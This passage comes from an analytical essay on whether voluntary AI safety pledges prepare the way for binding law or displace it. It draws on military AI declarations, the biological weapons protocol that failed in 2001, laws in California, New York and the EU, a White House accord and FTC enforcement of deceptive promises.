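The chemical weapons record is the better guide to commitments that outsiders can observe, such as publishing a report before a release. The biological weapons treaty is a closer match for commitments on security and internal testing, because it had no inspectors. This comparison is also limited, because the Soviet Union could keep tens of thousands of employees quiet for years, while AI companies have had trouble keeping far smaller secrets.

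### Declarations by states on military AI

Governments have made non-binding promises about their own use of AI in war. In February 2023, about sixty states, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague. The United States launched a separate political declaration that month, which more than fifty states had endorsed by late 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a "blueprint for action", but China, which attended, did not endorse it.

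Support was much lower at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its twenty principles, and that the United States and China declined. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed them. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing and training.

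A researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since a text that asks for more should attract fewer parties. But relations between the United States and its European allies had also worsened since 2024, so the wording may not be the main reason for the American refusal.

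The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The countries most able to build advanced military AI did not sign, so the 35 that did gained little assurance about the rivals they worry about most. The signatories also can't easily check one another, because armed forces rarely let foreigners examine the software that helps them choose targets.

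## Whether voluntary norms prepare or displace binding rules

The governments that endorsed the A Coruña principles couldn't know whether a treaty would follow. A party's reasons for keeping a voluntary norm depend partly on whether it expects binding rules later. If a company expects its safety promises to become law in two years, it has reason to start keeping them now, since it will need the staff and procedures anyway. If it expects the promises to prevent a law, it has reason to sign them and do only enough to avoid reviving demand for one.

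In the ten-company formula, an expected law lowers *a*, the cost saved by skipping the test, because the company would still have to pay part of that cost later. The expected law may also raise the penalty *s* if future inspectors can ask about past conduct. Both effects are weaker if the company thinks the norm has made a law less likely.

### Steps towards law and rivals to it

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe three routes to stronger cooperation. States can start with a general treaty and make it more precise, start with a few members and admit others, or start with a non-binding text and make it binding later. Abbott and Snidal think soft law is often preferable in its own right, even if it never becomes binding.

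International rules on the ozone layer and on bribing foreign officials began as soft instruments, and binding agreements followed once European governments came to see the benefits. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, accept such cases but think scholars have drawn too many of their examples from areas where the United States and the European Union agreed. When powerful states disagree, each may promote new rules to weaken existing ones it dislikes.

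Their argument also points to a limit of the prisoner's dilemma, which covers only whether to cooperate. States must choose the terms as well, and different terms favour different states. Two governments may both want a common standard and intend to keep it, yet each may want the other to be the one that changes its laws.

Trade in films is one of their examples. In the 1990s, the United States wanted World Trade Organization rules to open foreign markets to its films and television, while the European Union wanted to protect its own producers. European governments adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, and UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, adopted a global one in 2001. In 2005, UNESCO adopted a convention that only the United States and Israel opposed. The declarations were both a step towards a treaty and part of a campaign against existing trade law.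 Even the convention was binding mostly in form, since it imposed few real duties and let parties opt out of its conciliation procedure.

Shaffer and Pollack expect rivalry between non-binding and binding rules to change both. Governments bargain harder over a non-binding text if it might affect a trade dispute, so the text loses some of the informality that made it attractive. The binding rule becomes less certain because judges may have to take the competing text into account.

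This is mostly a theory about new rules that undermine existing ones, whereas the usual worry about AI pledges is that they may keep a law from passing at all.

### Restraint that averts a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how voluntary pollution cuts can displace a law in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies choose how much to cut before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, so companies can prevent it by cutting enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

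Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would make ten companies cut a total of 10 units of pollution. Each unit cut is worth 1 to the public and costs the industry 1, and campaigning for the law would cost the public 4. If the companies do nothing, the public gains 10 − 4 = 6 by campaigning. If they cut 6 units voluntarily, the law would add only 4 more, so campaigning would gain the public nothing. The public still gains 6, but the industry pays 6 instead of 10.

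The result depends on how hard it is to pass a law. If campaigning for one costs 12, there is no threat of a law and the companies don't have to cut anything. If it costs 1, they have to cut 9 units to avoid a law that would require 10, so avoiding it spares them only 1 unit.

The threat of regulation can also discourage companies from defecting from a voluntary norm. If ten companies each promise to cut 0.6 units and one does nothing, the total falls to 5.4 and a law becomes worth campaigning for. The defector then has to cut a full unit, so it would have done better to keep its promise. But if each had promised 0.7, one company could do nothing without provoking a law, because the other nine would still cut 6.3. Once a norm achieves more than is needed to avert regulation, its members can start to free-ride again.

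Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the model in American data on toxic emissions. Emissions fell more in places where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. But companies in those places may have had other reasons to clean up, such as local customers who cared about pollution.

The model also assumes that companies really make the cuts and that the public can see them. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it after the campaign ends, whereas an AI company can shorten its safety tests as soon as legislators lose interest. The threat works only if campaigners notice such a change and can organise again without too much expense or effort.

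Lyon and Maxwell later argued that government-run voluntary programmes tend to be weak, because officials often turn to them when they lack the political support for anything stronger. On this view, companies may infer from a government's reliance on pledges that they have little to fear.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention was already binding, so the question was whether its members would add a way to check compliance. Houser (2024) argues in *Reinforcing Global Biodefense* that without mandatory transparency or enforcement, the treaty works more like soft law. The members' voluntary annual reports could have been a first step towards inspections.

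Talks on a binding protocol began in 1995. According to Beard's *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), the protocol would have set up procedures for declarations, visits and continuous monitoring. By late July 2001 the chairman had a compromise text, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had supported using it as the basis for a decision, as Pearson, Dando and Sims recount in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

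On 25 July, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. The summary accompanying the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives two main reasons: the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, and it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that Mahley also expected the protocol to do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and that the United States would not accept the text "even with changes". The United States also refused to endorse further negotiations, according to Whitehair and Brugger, and the talks collapsed that summer.

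Mahley's doubts about verification were reasonable, given how easily Iraq's Al Hakam plant had passed as a pesticide factory. But even visits that can't prove a state innocent can reduce the gain from a secret programme if they make it slower, more expensive or somewhat more likely to be discovered. The concern about business secrets fits Shaffer and Pollack's point about terms, because a country with a large biotechnology industry has more to lose from visits than one with almost none.

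Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision to reject the protocol a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Defenders reply that the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments were holding out for terms that would have weakened the Convention. This is possible, since governments can accept a text as a basis for a decision without accepting its terms, but it was never tested because the United States refused.

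The voluntary reports don't seem to have displaced the protocol, since Mahley's main objections would have applied with or without them. Export controls are more likely to have done so. Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, wrote that governments had introduced controls on chemical and biological technology as an interim measure until negotiators could finish the chemical weapons treaty and strengthen the biological one. The controls then overtook disarmament as a main way of dealing with these weapons. Countries that could coordinate export controls through the Australia Group needed a protocol less, while those that faced the controls often resented them.

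Zanders also thought that near-universal acceptance made a weapons programme more costly to maintain, even for states outside the treaty, though it might tempt a state to arm if it expected to be the only one with such weapons. Besides verification, he wanted the treaty to give threatened members support that would reduce a defector's military advantage. In the formula, inspections raise *p*, while vaccines and medical aid lower *r*. The Convention entitles threatened members to assistance, but no organisation exists to arrange it.

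Both ideas are on the agenda again. In 2022 the members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, assistance to victims, and transparency. Its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). Six days later, officials circulated a seventh revision of the group's draft report. The group had five negotiating days left, and *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) gave December as the deadline. A review conference is due to consider the group's recommendations in 2027.

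The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates had made progress on a body to follow developments in science and technology. They remained deeply divided over transfer controls. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse risky exports. Export controls, which Zanders had described twenty-five years earlier as a temporary measure that had taken over, were still an obstacle to a stronger treaty.

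A government considering a secret programme in the late 1990s had to allow for inspections within a few years. After July 2001 it had much less reason to. No known programme clearly resulted from this change, though a well-hidden one might still be unknown.

### AI promises that became law

The AI commitments have moved towards law much faster. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty.

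Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The companies had promised most of this in 2023 or 2024. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply, so here soft law adds detail to hard law. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

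California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. According to the law's findings, leading developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois has also written some of these practices into law.

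This is good evidence that voluntary norms can prepare the way for binding ones. Legislators could copy documents that companies had already written, and companies could hardly call the requirements impossible. Anthropic supported the California bill partly on the ground that without it, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company in an assurance game would reason this way, though a leading company can also benefit when the law requires rivals to adopt practices it already follows.

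Lawmakers were more willing to require disclosure than restraint. An earlier version of the New York bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model binds them while it is in the document. A developer can remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause pledge under this law much as it did in February 2026. The most demanding promise received the weakest enforcement, which fits the pattern Downs and colleagues described.

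The new laws also make it harder to tell whether companies are complying voluntarily. Google published its Gemini 3 Pro reports promptly in November 2025, when European duties had been in force for three months and California's were about to begin. The company may have been preparing for the law as much as protecting its reputation.

### The accord and federal rules

Congress had passed no comparable law by September 2026, when six companies signed the White House accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the accord's combination of internal controls and independent audits resembles some proposals in Congress.

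The accord is for now a substitute for a federal law in practice, but there is little evidence that a law would have passed without it. Congress had failed to pass one in the three years before the accord, so the accord can't explain most of the delay. The Trump administration had preferred light regulation from the start, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The accord may still give legislators who oppose federal rules a better argument, since they can now point to an alternative.

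The Cato Institute makes a reasonable case for the accord's flexibility. AI changes quickly, and a statute that specifies tests may soon require the wrong ones. Companies don't have to wait for the government to license auditors and can choose ones who understand their systems. An audit can find a weakness before it causes harm, and its records may help a court decide whether an accident was due to recklessness or to a danger nobody had foreseen.

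This case is strongest for testing methods, which nobody has settled. It is weaker for duties that are unlikely to become outdated, such as reporting an escaped agent to the authorities. A law can also fix the duty and leave the method open, as the European Act does with its code of practice.

The Cato Institute also objects that a new frontier company that never signed would have no duty under the accord, and that smaller companies had no say in standards that may eventually apply to them. The accord calls for "robust" controls but doesn't specify who decides what is robust or what the government may do to a company that falls short. The institute worries that this gives the executive branch wide discretion to punish companies with little justification.

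That discretion can also weaken the norm. If a company expects punishment to depend on its relations with the White House, it gains more by maintaining good relations than by improving its controls. A company with good relations may expect *s* to be close to zero even if an auditor finds a serious breach.

Courts might apply the accord to developers that never signed it. In a negligence case, judges often consider what careful companies in an industry usually do, so a widely adopted audit could become part of the standard of reasonable care. A non-signatory might then have to explain why it had not done one. But this would happen only after someone was harmed and sued, and an early case could take years.

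### When a broken pledge is deceptive

A public promise can have legal consequences even if it never becomes a rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

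The FTC has for years enforced privacy promises that companies made voluntarily. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its promises about users' data, and the settlement became an order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. A company usually pays no fine for a first deceptive statement of this kind and faces a heavy penalty only if it violates the resulting order.

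The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that says an independent auditor has approved its controls when none has. The Cato Institute sees this possibility as an advantage of the accord, because the government could punish false promises without first writing detailed rules. In the formula, the FTC would supply a penalty that doesn't depend on rival companies' willingness to impose one.

The power applies only to what a company tells the public, so it doesn't reach a developer that promises nothing. A developer that announces a change of policy before acting on it has probably not deceived anyone. The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to customers, which is easier for a promise to protect their data than for a promise to test whether a model could help a stranger make a virus.

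Enforcement also makes vague promises safer than precise ones. A company that promised only "robust" testing can defend almost any test as robust.

Even an honest company may prefer a vague promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it expects to keep a promise of six weeks' testing but sees a 10 per cent chance that an emergency will force it to release early. If the precise promise earns goodwill worth 4 and breaking it would bring legal losses of 50, the promise has an expected value of 4 − (0.1 × 50) = −1. A vague promise that earns goodwill worth 3 and carries almost no legal risk is the better choice. This preference grows stronger as the FTC punishes false statements more reliably.

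A norm that loses precision can spread easily, but violations become harder to prove. Shelton's project found better compliance with specific rules, so the loss of precision may reduce compliance more than the legal threat increases it.

California's law deals with part of this problem. Large developers can't avoid risk by saying nothing, because they must publish a framework covering certain subjects, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But each developer still sets its own thresholds and can word them loosely. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies these duties cover, all of which have annual revenues of at least $500 million.

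The accord's signatories have promised to develop common standards, which could define "robust" in measurable terms. But agreeing to such a definition would make each signatory's own promise easier to enforce, so its lawyers may advise against it.
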